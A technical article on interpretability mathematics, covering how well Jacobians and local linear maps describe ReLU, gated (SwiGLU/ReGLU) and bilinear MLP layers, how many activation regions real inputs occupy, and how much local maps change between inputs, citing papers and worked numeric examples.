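f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x)δ + Σₖ (gₖ · δ)(uₖ · δ) oₖ, for all k whose gate is on

At p = 1 and q = 2, a ReGLU unit has output 2 and slopes of 2 in p and 1 in q. Raising both p and q by 2 gives an output of 12. The slopes predict 8, and the missing 4 is the product of the two changes. The slopes at the new point are 4 and 3. Averaging the old and new slopes gives 3 and 2, which correctly predict the rise of 10. For a quadratic function, the mean of the Jacobians at the two ends equals the average along the path. In the ReLU example of the previous section, the mean of the two ends wrongly predicted no change.

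When p crosses zero from below, the unit's gradient jumps by q g, so the size and sign of the jump depend on the value q at the crossing. In a plain ReLU unit, the gradient always jumps by the same amount. Squared ReLU is the special case in which the gate and value vectors are equal, since ReLU(p) × p is the square of ReLU(p). Then q equals p, so q is zero at the crossing and the gradient doesn't jump.

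Removing the activation function altogether leaves a bilinear layer, which multiplies the two projections directly. It has no gates to switch, and a single quadratic formula holds for all inputs. Doubling x makes the output four times as large, and differentiating along that direction gives

J(x)x = 2 f(x)

The local map at x therefore predicts that shrinking the input to zero will change the output by −2f(x), but the true change is −f(x). The same factor of two applies to a ReGLU layer without biases, because no gates switch as x shrinks toward zero. A transcoder built from plain ReLU latents can approximate these curved surfaces only with flat pieces.

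SwiGLU layers come close to this behaviour when their gates are strongly positive. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found a natural case while studying massive activations, which are extreme values that a few tokens develop in a few entries of the residual stream. In Llama 2 7B, an early MLP layer produces them. For the affected tokens, applying SiLU to the vector of gate inputs barely changed its direction or length, so the layer was nearly bilinear. Each output entry k was then approximately xᵀSₖx for a fixed symmetric matrix Sₖ, and in the entries with extreme values one eigenvalue λ of Sₖ dominated all the others. If s is the corresponding eigenvector, the output is roughly

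λ (s · x)²

with gradient 2λ(s · x)s. In this formula the slope is proportional to how far x already extends along s. It is zero for an input with no component along s, and a Jacobian taken there would give no sign that the layer can amplify this direction enormously.

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested the near-bilinear account in six models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that only one roughly satisfied it. They also proved that when one entry of a SwiGLU layer's input takes a large value t and the rest stay fixed, the output approaches t² times a constant vector. Only units whose gate weight on that entry is positive contribute to this vector, because the other gates do not open. Quadratic growth therefore does not require SiLU to leave the whole gate vector unchanged.

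In LLaMA-3.2-1B, entry 894 of one early layer's input had this effect. In one sequence of five random tokens, the entry was 8.8 for the first token and between −0.8 and 1.1 for the others, and only the first token developed massive activations. When the researchers fed the layer random vectors, extreme outputs appeared if the largest number was in entry 894, but not if it was in either of two other entries. A slope measured at one of the ordinary tokens would badly underestimate the effect of raising the entry to 8.8. Even if the output were already proportional to t² at t = 1, the slope there would predict a rise of 15.6 in t², while the true rise is about 76. *PowLU* (2026) attributes outliers during training to the same quadratic growth and proposes an activation function that limits it, tested in models of 7.9 and 124 billion parameters.

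### The detached Jacobian

A different matrix, which Golden (2025) calls the detached Jacobian in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, can reproduce the output of a gated network almost perfectly. The method runs the model normally on one text, then computes derivatives while treating certain intermediate results as constants. These constants are the gate output SiLU(Gx) in SwiGLU layers, the softmax weights in attention layers, and the divisor in normalization layers. With these fixed, every remaining step is linear, and multiplying the resulting matrices by the input embeddings gives back the model's final output vector.

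Golden tested two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 on the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the". The standard deviation of the error, divided by that of the output, was about 10⁻⁶ with 32-bit numbers and about 10⁻³ with 16-bit numbers. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same embeddings, did not reproduce the output. The largest model in the whole study was a quantized Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

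This accuracy follows from the construction. For a single SwiGLU layer at the input x*, the detached Jacobian is

J⁺ = W₂ diag(SiLU(Gx*)) U

Multiplying J⁺ by x* repeats the layer's own computation, so the result must equal f(x*) up to rounding. Any function that can be written as an input-dependent matrix times the input will pass the same test, however strongly the matrix varies. Unlike the true derivative, J⁺ has no gate term.

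The choice of what to freeze isn't unique either. SiLU(p) is p times the sigmoid of p, so h is the product of p, the sigmoid of p, and the value q. We can instead freeze the sigmoid and q and keep p as the variable. At p = 1 and q = 2, both versions reproduce the output exactly but assign it to different branches.

| Map at p = 1, q = 2 | Slope in p | Slope in q | Slopes times (p, q) | Predicted change when p falls to −3 |
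|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 1.86 | 0.73 | 3.32 | −7.42 |
| Gate frozen | 0 | 0.73 | 1.46 | 0 |
| Value frozen | 1.46 | 0 | 1.46 | −5.85 |

The true output is 1.46, a change of −1.75, which none of the three maps predicts. Golden's map, which freezes the gate, is correct for any change that keeps p fixed, but it does not account for any change in the gate.

The derivative describes how a layer's output responds to a change in the input x, while the detached matrix gives coefficients that reproduce the output when multiplied by x. For a plain ReLU layer without biases, the two matrices are the same, because within a region the layer is f(x) = Jx. Golden built on earlier work by Mohan and colleagues that used this property in image-denoising networks. Gating and normalization make the matrices differ, most clearly in the normalization step. Jaca and colleagues point out that the derivative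 of this step removes any component along x, so multiplying it by x gives zero. This happens because making x longer does not change the normalized vector. Multiplying the detached matrix by x returns the full normalized vector.

Golden states that the detached Jacobian holds only at the input where it was computed, that it would be extremely different a short distance away, and that the network is not piecewise linear. He adds that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always embeddings from a fixed list of tokens. This is a fair point when explaining how a model processed one particular text. It doesn't apply to interventions inside the network, where removing a feature produces a vector that need not match any token, and the matrix still has to be computed again for each new text.

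In one pilot experiment, he applied the matrix to new inputs. He took the detached Jacobian of a middle layer for a phrase such as "The Golden Gate", multiplied it by the embeddings of an unrelated prompt, and blended the result into that layer's activations. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge. The matrix therefore carries content from the text it came from. It did not predict the layer's response to the new prompt, because a correct prediction would have left the continuation unchanged.

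### Where trained gates operate

How much this matters in practice depends on the values of p and q in trained models. If nearly all gate inputs were large and positive, a SwiGLU layer would be close to bilinear, and if they were large and negative, its output would be close to zero. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, measured gate inputs on about a million validation tokens in small language models, with three training runs at each size. They counted how often p exceeded 0.88 and how much of the layer's activity came from those cases. They also changed the gate function above 0.88 without retraining the models.

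| Measurement | 9M parameters | 30M parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gate inputs above 0.88 | 2.7% | 5.0% |
| Their share of the squared gate outputs | 33.7% | 50.9% |
| Their share of the squared products SiLU(p)q | 49.0% | 54.9% |
| Rise in loss when gate outputs stay at their 0.88 level above that point | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Rise in loss when gate outputs are set to zero above that point | 0.40 | 0.96 |

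At least 95 percent of gate inputs were therefore at or below 0.88, either in the curved band or on the flat side, but the count does not give the number in each. The few gates above 0.88 carried about half of the squared activity, so the typical gate sits on a different part of the curve from the gates that matter most for the output. SiLU's slope at p = 0.88 is 0.89 and still rising, so a gate above this threshold is not necessarily in its nearly straight part.

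Holding the gate's output at 0.62 for inputs above 0.88 removes the gate term from the Jacobian there but keeps the value term, with a coefficient of 0.62. Setting the output to zero there removes both terms, and it raised the loss about 8 to 13 times as much. Ge and colleagues also trained models from scratch with a gate function that peaks at an input of 0.88 and then falls back toward zero. These models still came within about 0.1 percent of SwiGLU's loss. The range in which SwiGLU's gates operate therefore seems to be an adaptation to the shape of SiLU, at least in models this small.

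For larger models, most available measurements are of how many units are inactive. *Stochastic activations* (2025) compared ReLU and SiLU gates in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The ReLU version had many exact zeros, while the SiLU outputs were not sparse. Often the input to ReLU was itself zero, and many of the corresponding weight rows had shrunk to less than a thousandth of the average length. Slopes that are zero for this reason stay zero at every input.

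*BitSparse* (2026) measured the share of zeros in layers with squared ReLU. In a model with 162 million parameters, it rose from about 50 percent at the start of training to 82 percent. In Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters, it averaged 92.7 percent and was at least 91.7 percent in each of 256 batches. These batch averages don't show whether the same units are off each time or which units switch between two inputs.

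Models can depend on SiLU's small negative outputs. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) altered the activation function in a selected group of units that it calls Wasserstein neurons. Reversing the sign of their negative outputs did more damage than setting those outputs to zero. With 2 percent of neurons altered, reversing the sign also did more damage than removing the positive outputs. The sign of a nearly closed gate therefore matters, and it determines whether raising the value raises or lowers the unit's output.

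*Prox* examined the product of gate and value and found that it clustered sharply around zero in one layer of Qwen3-8B. Keeping only the largest 30 percent of products in each layer raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by less than 3 percent in most of the models tested. Methods that ranked units by the gate alone or the value alone lost more accuracy as they skipped more units. *Prox* attributes this loss to the gate and the value each carrying only part of the information about the product.

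However, a unit with a small product can still have a large slope. A unit with p = 3 and q = 0 outputs zero and would be among the first skipped, yet its slope in q is 2.86, almost four times that of the unit in the earlier example. Skipping it leaves the output at the current input unchanged but removes one of the stronger terms from the Jacobian, which would cause an error as soon as some other feature moved q away from zero.

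## How many activation regions real inputs occupy

In a ReLU layer, a Jacobian measured at one input is exact at every other input in the same activation region. How useful this is depends on how often real inputs share a region, which most published region counts don't measure. Some give the largest number of regions an architecture could have under any weights. Others give the number a particular network has over its whole input space, including regions that contain no real inputs. The number of regions that contain real inputs can be far smaller than either.

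The three-unit layer from the section on ReLU has eight possible activation patterns, but only seven of them have a region. The two inputs compared in that section, (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9), lie in two of those regions.

### Counting the regions of one layer

With two inputs, each unit's boundary is a line, and we can count the regions by adding the lines one at a time. The first line cuts the plane into 2 regions. The second line crosses the first, which divides it into two pieces. Each piece cuts an existing region in two, so there are now 4 regions. The third line crosses both earlier lines, so it has three pieces and brings the total to 7. With N units and d inputs, the same argument gives

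R(N, d) = C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, d)

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of N. For three units and two inputs the sum is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. If a layer has no more units than inputs, the sum equals 2ᴺ and every pattern has a region.

The formula is an upper bound for any weights, and a layer has fewer regions only if some boundaries are parallel or too many of them meet in one place. Hanin and Rolnick point out that this doesn't happen when the weights and biases are random, so every such layer has exactly R(N, d) regions. Training moves the boundaries, but it can't change the total unless it produces one of these arrangements. For a single layer, we can therefore infer almost nothing from the total about what the layer has learned.

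Layers without biases are an exception, because all their boundaries pass through the origin. Three lines through the origin make 6 regions instead of 7, and the general count becomes 2R(N − 1, d − 1).

| Units | Inputs | Possible patterns | Regions, with biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| 96 | 2 | about 8 × 10²⁸ | 4,657 |
| 256 | 64 | about 10⁷⁷ | about 3 × 10⁶¹ |
| 3,072 | 768 | about 10⁹²⁵ | about 10⁷⁴⁹ |
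| 16,384 | 4,096 | about 10⁴⁹³² | about 10³⁹⁹⁹ |

The row with 3,072 units has the widths of an MLP layer in GPT-2 small. Only about one in 10¹⁷⁶ of its patterns is geometrically possible, which leaves about 10⁷⁴⁹. Each token gives the layer one input, so ten trillion tokens could occupy at most 10¹³ regions. The formula therefore doesn't limit how many regions the data occupy at this width, and every token could be in a different region.

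The formula is more useful for interventions, which cover only part of the input space. Changing one feature moves the input along a line, which crosses at most 3,073 regions in a layer of 3,072 units. Changing d features together moves it within a d-dimensional flat space, which crosses at most R(N, d) regions. For the same layer, this limit is 4.7 million regions for two features, about 2 × 10¹⁵ for five, and about 10⁷⁶ for 32, the number of latents that Farnik and colleagues' SAEs keep for each token.

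### Average counts in deep networks

The largest possible number of regions in a deep network can be far greater than the number in a typical network. A unit in a later layer can switch more than once along a line, so suitable weights can multiply the number of regions from layer to layer. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, cite a construction by Telgarsky that produces a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 units, so 64 units produce more than a million teeth. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of such a network, most of the linear pieces disappeared.

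They therefore asked how many regions a network has on average when its weights and biases are random. For a network with a one-dimensional input, they prove that the average number of regions in an interval is roughly proportional to the interval's length times the total number of units. The same holds along any fixed curve through a higher-dimensional input space. Depth enters the result only through the number of units.

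The argument applies to each unit separately. A unit adds a boundary wherever its weighted sum crosses a threshold set by its bias. To cross the threshold many times, the sum must oscillate around it. If the sum's slope is moderate, it can oscillate only over a narrow range, and a random bias is unlikely to put the threshold within that range. Each unit therefore contributes a roughly constant number of crossings on average. In a single layer, each unit switches at most once along a straight line. The theorem gives a similar result for deep networks, but only as an average over random weights.

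The Jacobian at an input is exact within a radius set by the nearest region boundary. For an input drawn uniformly from the unit cube, the average distance to that boundary is at least a constant divided by the number of units, so this lower bound shrinks as the network grows.

To test these results after training, Hanin and Rolnick trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. The networks reached 95 to 98 percent accuracy on test images. In each of six training runs, they counted regions along 100 lines, each passing through the origin and a random training image. At the start of training, the count was very close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training and then rose again, but always stayed within a small factor of its initial value.

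To measure the distance to the nearest boundary, they sampled 10,000 random points with the same mean and variance as the training images and averaged over 12 runs. The average distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of units. For a network of 200 units, that is between about 0.002 and 0.0075. Distances were similar when they used actual training or test images instead of random points.

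### The bound in higher dimensions

The proof in Hanin and Rolnick's later paper, on activation patterns, covers inputs of any dimension. It bounds the average number of activation regions per unit volume, within any sufficiently large cube of inputs, by

(T × number of units)ᵈ / d!

where d is the number of inputs and T is a constant. If there are fewer units than inputs, the bound is 2 to the power of the number of units instead. The theorem makes four assumptions:

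- The weights are random and have a probability density.
- The biases also have a density, whatever the values of the weights and the other biases.
- The gradients of the units have bounded average size at every input.
- The density of the biases is bounded, so they don't cluster too tightly around one value.

The last two assumptions set T. At initialization, wide networks with standard random weights satisfy both. Trained weights can also be treated as random because their starting point was random, but the theorem applies to them only if T stays moderate. Hanin and Rolnick acknowledged that nothing guarantees this in advance. They also excluded networks that reuse weights in several places, and had not checked the details for residual connections, which every transformer has.

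Because the bound is a density, it depends on the scale of the inputs. Multiplying all biases by ten stretches every region tenfold in each direction, but the total number of regions stays the same.

The experiments again gave region counts close to those of a single layer. On planes through the origin and two random MNIST images, the count before training was near half the square of the number of units. For a network with three layers of 20 units, that is about 1,800, while a single layer of 60 units has exactly 1,831 regions in a plane. The count changed little over 20 epochs of training.

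Hanin and Rolnick then chose tasks where having more regions should help. They replaced some of the MNIST labels with random ones, which a network with three layers of 32 units had to memorize. Along a line, where they expected about 96 regions, the count grew slightly with the amount of memorization. They also trained the same architecture on random binary labels for points in a plane, starting from about 4,608 regions. The count again rose with the difficulty of the task, until the task was too hard for training to succeed. Across different learning rates and initial weight scales, the count never exceeded a small multiple of its starting value.

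These results show that the sawtooth construction is a poor guide to trained networks. The experiments counted regions only on lines and planes, so they do not show that the total number of regions is small. The counting method adds units one at a time and finds every existing region that the new unit's boundary cuts, which becomes slow in higher dimensions as the number of regions grows. In the full input space of 784 pixels, the memorizing network has far fewer units than inputs, so the theorem's bound is 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸, which equals the number of possible activation patterns and so excludes none of them.

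At transformer width, the exponent makes the bound very large. A plain ReLU network with 768 inputs and twelve layers of 3,072 units has 36,864 units in total. With T = 1, the bound is about 10¹⁶²³ regions per unit volume, which is far below the 10¹¹⁰⁹⁷ possible patterns but still far above the number of tokens in any corpus. With T = 2, the bound is 2⁷⁶⁸ (about 10²³¹) times larger. The theorem's main finding, that depth adds little beyond the number of units, is useful for changes along one or two directions. How often two unrelated inputs share a region depends on the data.

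### Patterns counted on data

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) counted the patterns that a small trained transformer used on a large set of inputs. The model has two layers and 104,448 parameters. Each MLP layer has 64 inputs and 256 ReLU units, and no linear layer has biases. The model reads strings made from three kinds of brackets and, at every position, must identify the current bracket, the nesting depth and whether the string so far is valid. Half of the training strings were valid and half were random.

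| | First MLP layer | Second MLP layer |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 220,738 | 220,738 |
| Distinct patterns | 67,313 | 145,834 |
| Samples per pattern | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| Patterns that must have occurred only once | no minimum | at least 70,930 |

The last row follows from the totals. If every pattern in the second layer had occurred at least twice, there would have been at least 291,668 samples. There were 70,930 fewer, so at least that many patterns occurred only once. So at least about a third of the samples were the only ones in their regions, and a Jacobian taken at one of them is not exact for any other sample in the set.

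Inputs shared patterns more often in the first layer, though part of this may be because some inputs were identical. There are only six bracket tokens, and two strings that begin with the same brackets give the model the same vectors at those positions. Identical inputs have the same Jacobian in any network, so these repeats don't show that a Jacobian transfers to a different input. One of the attention heads before this MLP layer also averages opening and closing brackets over the string, which can give the MLP similar inputs for different strings.

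McCann concludes that the MLP layers use many units together to divide up their inputs, rather than a few units that each detect one feature. A handwritten version of the algorithm needed 15 units, while the trained layers used all 256. Even so, the visited patterns are a tiny fraction of those geometrically possible, since a layer of this size without biases can have about 10⁶¹ regions.

The number of distinct patterns found depends heavily on the number of samples and can never exceed it. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next sample will have a new pattern is the share of samples whose pattern occurred exactly once, which is at least 32 percent for the second layer. This suggests that the count was still rising, although the estimate assumes independent samples and positions in the same string are not independent. With more data, the number of patterns would grow and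 the number of samples per pattern would probably grow too, so neither 145,834 nor 1.5 is a fixed property of the layer.

The evidence also comes only from a preprint by a single independent researcher, and from a model trained on an artificial language with nine meaningful tokens. A limited search found no comparable count for a larger language model. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) has the nearest measurement, a record of which tokens activate each individual unit. In the lower half of the largest models, a substantial share of units responded to only one to five tokens. Units in larger models generally responded to fewer tokens than those in smaller models.

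We cannot work out how many combinations occur from counts for single units, but the counts suggest a limit on which inputs can share an activation pattern. If a unit is on only for one token, an input that turns it on cannot share a pattern with an input that has a different token. A layer with many such units separates its inputs at least by token, even though most of these units are off most of the time.

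Sparsity alone does not make shared patterns common either. *BitSparse* found that about 93 percent of activations were zero in the MLP layers of Nemotron-H. If 7 percent of 3,072 units are on, there are still more than 10³⁰⁰ ways to choose them. Real inputs use only some of these combinations, but two inputs share a region only if they match on every unit. Two inputs that match on 99 percent of 3,072 units still differ in about 31 of them and lie in different regions, though their local maps may be similar.

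### The polytope lens

Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, used near matches of this kind to look for meaning. They call an activation region a polytope and its activation pattern a spline code. A code has one binary digit for each unit and can cover several layers. They proposed that a feature might correspond to a group of neighbouring regions, in which the network processes inputs similarly. They meant this to add to the view that features are directions, since a direction alone does not determine which units switch on.

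Their language experiments used GPT-2, which has GELU units and therefore no exact regions. They set each digit of the code to 1 if the unit was above its threshold and to 0 otherwise, so units with quite different slopes can get the same digit. GELU's slope is 0.58 at z = 0.1 and 1.01 at z = 3, but the digit is 1 for both. At z = −0.1 the slope is 0.42, much closer to the slope at 0.1, but the digit is 0. Two inputs with the same binary code can therefore have different Jacobians in GPT-2, which can't happen in a ReLU layer.

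For smooth functions, Black and colleagues point to an extension by Balestriero and Baraniuk that replaces each digit with a number between 0 and 1. GELU then becomes a weighted mixture of the two ReLU pieces, 0 and z, where the weight on z is the normal probability from GELU's definition. The mixture reproduces the output exactly, but the weight isn't the slope, because it changes with z. At z = 1 the weight is 0.84 and the slope is 1.08. The detached Jacobian in the previous section differs from the true one for the same reason.

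The clustering experiment used tokens from a random sample of the test set of the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points, grouped the tokens by the number of digits in which their codes differed. Many clusters had a recognizable theme. In early layers, one cluster contained "http" and "https". In later layers, clusters contained terms for groups of patients in medical trials, expressions for spans of time, and decimal points in numbers. Some codes covered three or more layers, or at least 9,216 digits in GPT-2 small.

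Black and colleagues found it mildly surprising that the clusters made sense without the sizes of the activations. They explain that a code imposes many inequalities, which confine the input to a small part of the space. Geometry also gives a reason to expect the result. If the boundaries were random hyperplanes through the origin, two codes would differ, on average, in a share of their digits equal to the angle between the two inputs divided by 180 degrees. With thousands of units, comparing codes would be close to comparing directions, so clustering by code should give groups much like those from clustering the vectors themselves, even if the boundaries have no special relation to meaning.

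Two other results fit this reading. Clustering the raw activations also produced mostly coherent groups. When Black and colleagues used a method that ignores region boundaries to search for 64 directions in layer 4 of GPT-2 small, most of the directions they examined also had a consistent meaning. They took this as evidence that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer. The experiment grouped similar codes but did not count how many tokens had identical ones, so it gives no figure to compare with McCann's.

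### Are boundaries denser between different things?

A more specific prediction was that training places more boundaries between inputs with different meanings. Black and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, an image classifier with ReLU units. They passed pairs of images through the network and recorded their activation vectors at a late layer. They then counted the units from that layer to the output that were active for one image but not the other, and divided the count by the distance between the vectors. The division matters because images of different classes are usually farther apart, so they would have more boundaries between them anyway.

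In the trained network, the density was slightly lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶). The p-value is so low partly because there were many pairs. An untrained network did not show this difference. The gap widened toward the output, where features are more related to the class. The pattern was weaker along curved paths between the activations of two images.

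The count also misses units in later layers that switch on and off again along the path. If these double switches were more common on paths between classes, the method would understate the difference. The result supports some relation between boundaries and image classes, but it provides no evidence about text because the researchers did not measure density in GPT-2.

Multiplying a layer's activation vector by a growing factor eventually changes the predicted class, and their third prediction was that this would happen where the vector crossed many boundaries. The evidence only partly supported this. Boundaries were densest about halfway between the original vector and the origin, so shrinking the vector crossed many of them. Enlarging it crossed fewer and fewer, but the predicted class still changed several times.

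The predicted class can change within a single region. The class scores there are Jx + c, and multiplying x by a factor scales Jx but not the offset c. As the factor grows, one score can overtake another without any unit changing state. Low boundary density therefore means that the same local map continues to hold, but the output can still change a great deal.

### Normalization and the direction of a vector

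Neel Nanda, one of the developers of transcoders, raised an objection when the work appeared on the Alignment Forum. A transformer applies LayerNorm, which rescales the activation vector to a fixed length, every time an MLP layer reads from the residual stream. Rescaling preserves the vector's direction but could move it out of the right region, which would be a problem if features are regions rather than directions. The scaling factor also depends on all the features present at once, so it would be hard for the model to control. Nanda argued that training should therefore strongly favor meaningful directions over meaningful regions. Another commenter suggested that some GPT-2 models have one very large direction in the residual stream, which might preserve some information about scale after LayerNorm.

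Sharkey told Nanda that the argument seemed reasonable, but that a network can have both regions and directions. If all boundaries pass through the origin, every region extends outward without limit and behaves much like a set of directions. He said that each layer is still nonlinear after normalization, so an explanation would probably still have to account for the nonlinearity somewhere, and he acknowledged that the group had not thought much about LayerNorm. Nanda answered that the direction view had never required the network to be linear, because nonlinear steps can turn one set of meaningful directions into another.

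McCann's model is an example of Sharkey's special case. It has no biases, so all boundaries of an MLP layer pass through the origin, and scaling up an input never changes its activation pattern. GPT-2 has biases, but a later post, *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic*, argues that an input's length still doesn't affect its pattern in a single layer. LayerNorm maps all vectors with the same direction to the same point on a sphere, so no boundary in the layer can separate them. The post uses "monosemantic" only to mean that all vectors with one direction undergo the same local map.

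For example, in the three-unit layer, the input (0.3, 0.4) leaves the sum unit off, and doubling it to (0.6, 0.8) turns that unit on. If we first rescale each input to length 1, both inputs become (0.6, 0.8) and turn all three units on.

A commenter on the post pointed out that the argument applies to scaling the whole vector, while a feature is normally only one part of a sum. Adding or removing a feature turns the vector toward a different point on the sphere. In the example, subtracting 1 from the first coordinate of (0.6, 0.8) gives (−0.4, 0.8), which rescales to about (−0.45, 0.89). Only the x₂ unit is still on, so two units have switched. Normalization also does little to reduce the number of regions, because LayerNorm removes only the vector's length and mean, leaving 766 of GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions.

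The post's author agreed with the caveat and suggested gradually turning a normalized vector toward a chosen direction and measuring how smoothly the MLP layer's output changes. If many small switches average out, the output could change smoothly even as the vector crosses hundreds of boundaries.

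## How much the local map changes between inputs

An input vector can cross hundreds of activation boundaries and end up with almost the same Jacobian, so the number of boundaries crossed does not measure how much the local map has changed. When unit k switches on or off, the Jacobian changes by oₖwₖᵀ, where wₖ and oₖ are the unit's input and output weights. The size of this change depends on those weights, and later switches can add to it or undo it.

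The count determines little about how much the local map changes between inputs, as four functions of one input show. Each rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and a ReLU layer of at most 1,000 units can produce any of them.

| Function | Slopes | Switches | Largest gap from y = x | Area between function and y = x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow ripple | alternately 0.99 and 1.01 | 999 | 0.00001 | 0.000005 |
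| Steep ripple | alternately −1 and 3 | 999 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Gradual bend | from 0.001 to 1.999 in steps of 0.002 | 999 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Single bend | 0, then 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

A switch in the shallow ripple changes the slope ten times as much as a switch in the gradual bend. The ripple still stays close to the line because its slope changes alternate in sign, while those of the gradual bend add up. The single bend has only one switch but strays furthest from the line.

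A function can be almost linear as a whole even though its local maps differ from each other and from the line that describes it. The steep ripple is an example. The line y = x predicts any change in the ripple's output to within 0.002, so for large steps the function is practically linear. But the ripple's slope is −1 or 3 everywhere, never 1, so a Jacobian taken at any input predicts large changes badly.

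### Comparing two local maps

The most direct comparison subtracts one Jacobian from the other and divides by the size of the first:

D(x, y) = ‖J(x) − J(y)‖ / ‖J(x)‖

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For a ReLU layer we can estimate D from the activation patterns. Random vectors with hundreds of entries are nearly perpendicular, so if the weights were random, the squared norms of the matrices oₖwₖᵀ would simply add up. If those matrices were also similar in size, D would be roughly

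√(number of units that switched / number of units on at x)

In the earlier example of two patterns that differ in 31 of 3,072 units, D is about 0.14 if half the units are on. If only 7 percent are on, as in the sparse Nemotron-H layers, the same number of differing units gives a D of about 0.38. Two unrelated patterns with half the units on differ in about half their units, so D is about 1 and the difference is about as large as the Jacobian itself. These values are rough guides because trained weights are neither random nor equal in size.

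D weights every input direction equally, but real changes may use only a few directions. In the three-unit layer, the slopes at (0.3, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.9) are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so D is 2. But for a small step that raises x₁ and lowers x₂ equally, both slopes correctly give zero change in the output. D also depends on what the map includes. Suppose the Jacobians of an MLP layer with 768 inputs have norm 10 and D is 1. Adding the residual connection adds the identity matrix to both Jacobians. Their difference stays the same, but their norm rises to about 29, so D falls to about 0.34.

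The other approach compares outputs. We take the Jacobian from x, apply it to a change δ at y, and measure the error as a share of the true change:

E = ‖f(y + δ) − f(y) − J(x)δ‖ / ‖f(y + δ) − f(y)‖

E measures whether a slope holds over a large change when y = x, and whether it transfers to another input when y is different. E is closer to what a user of the Jacobian wants to know, but it covers only the changes we try and becomes unstable when the true change is close to zero. It can also miss errors that cancel, as in the three-unit layer when y rises and then returns to its starting value.

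### Regions and nonlinearity in image classifiers

*Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders et al., 2022) tested whether the number of regions tracks nonlinearity in trained networks of realistic size. It used two convolutional ReLU classifiers, VGG8 and ResNet18, trained on small images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Earlier studies either computed the region boundaries exactly, which was too slow for such networks, or compared activation patterns at equally spaced points along a line, which can miss small regions.

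Their algorithm instead moves from boundary to boundary along a line:

1. Run the network at the current input, and pass the direction of travel through the same layers with the current activation pattern held fixed.
2. For every unit in every layer, compute how far the input can move before the unit's weighted sum reaches zero.
3. Take the smallest of these distances, step just past that boundary, and repeat.

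The procedure needs one pass through the network for each region, and it also gives the region's length along the line. It moves at least 10⁻⁶ at each step so that it doesn't get stuck. About 2 percent of the regions found were at most that long.

They then compared the count with a measure of nonlinearity. Along the path between two inputs, they integrated the absolute gap between the network's output and a straight line joining its outputs at the two ends. They call the result absolute deviation. For the four functions above, it is the area in the last column, which is tiny for both ripples. The steep ripple would score low even though its neighbouring slopes differ by 4, so a low absolute deviation does not show that Jacobians agree.

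Region density and absolute deviation differed most clearly when Gamba and colleagues varied the width of ResNet18 and trained it on CIFAR-10 with 20 percent of the labels corrupted. In this setting, test error rises with width as networks become just able to memorize the corrupted labels, then falls again for much wider networks, a pattern known as double descent. Region density rose steadily with width, while absolute deviation rose and then fell with the test error. The widest networks thus had the most regions along a path but were closer to linear along it than narrower ones. Gamba and colleagues explain that in a network with spare capacity, many neighbouring regions can have nearly the same affine map.

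As expected, absolute deviation was also lower in networks trained with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images, and higher in networks that had to fit noisier labels. Region density along the same kinds of path was a poor way to distinguish generalizing networks from memorizing ones.

Researchers still take measurements along paths between data points. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) fits polynomials to a network's predictions along such paths and uses their degree to measure complexity. Fitting polynomials does not require activation regions, so the method can also cover smooth activation functions. Discrete inputs such as text have no intermediate points between them, so their paths run through a continuous representation space.

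### The best single linear map for each layer

Some of the most detailed measurements for language models come from a series of preprints by one author. In *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, Balogh (2026) recorded the inputs and outputs of all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 small on Wikipedia text. For each layer, he used least squares over all tokens to find the matrix W and offset b that best predict the output from the input x as Wx + b. The residual is the part of the output that no single linear map can supply.

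The leftover part had an average length of 8.2 in layer 1 and grew with depth to 44.1 in layer 11, the last. Length alone doesn't show how nonlinear a layer is, because a layer with larger outputs can have a larger leftover part. For layer 11, Balogh's output lengths for groups of tokens average about 86, so the leftover part is about half as long as the output. He gives no output lengths for the other layers, and some of the growth with depth may only reflect larger outputs.

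The fitted W is related to the Jacobian, although the fit uses no derivatives. If the inputs were Gaussian, W would equal the Jacobian averaged over all inputs, by Stein's lemma. Real activations are not Gaussian, so the match is only approximate. In the steep ripple, the average slope and the slope of the best line are both 1, but no individual slope is near 1.

Balogh then tried to predict the remainder with polynomials of degree 2 to 7. He took the 10 percent of tokens with the largest remainders, reduced their inputs to 50 dimensions, fitted the polynomials on 70 percent of these tokens and tested them on the rest. The score is R², the share of variance that the fit predicts. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the mean.

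| Layer of GPT-2 small | Highest R² of any polynomial fit |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0.06 |
| 11 | 0.26 |

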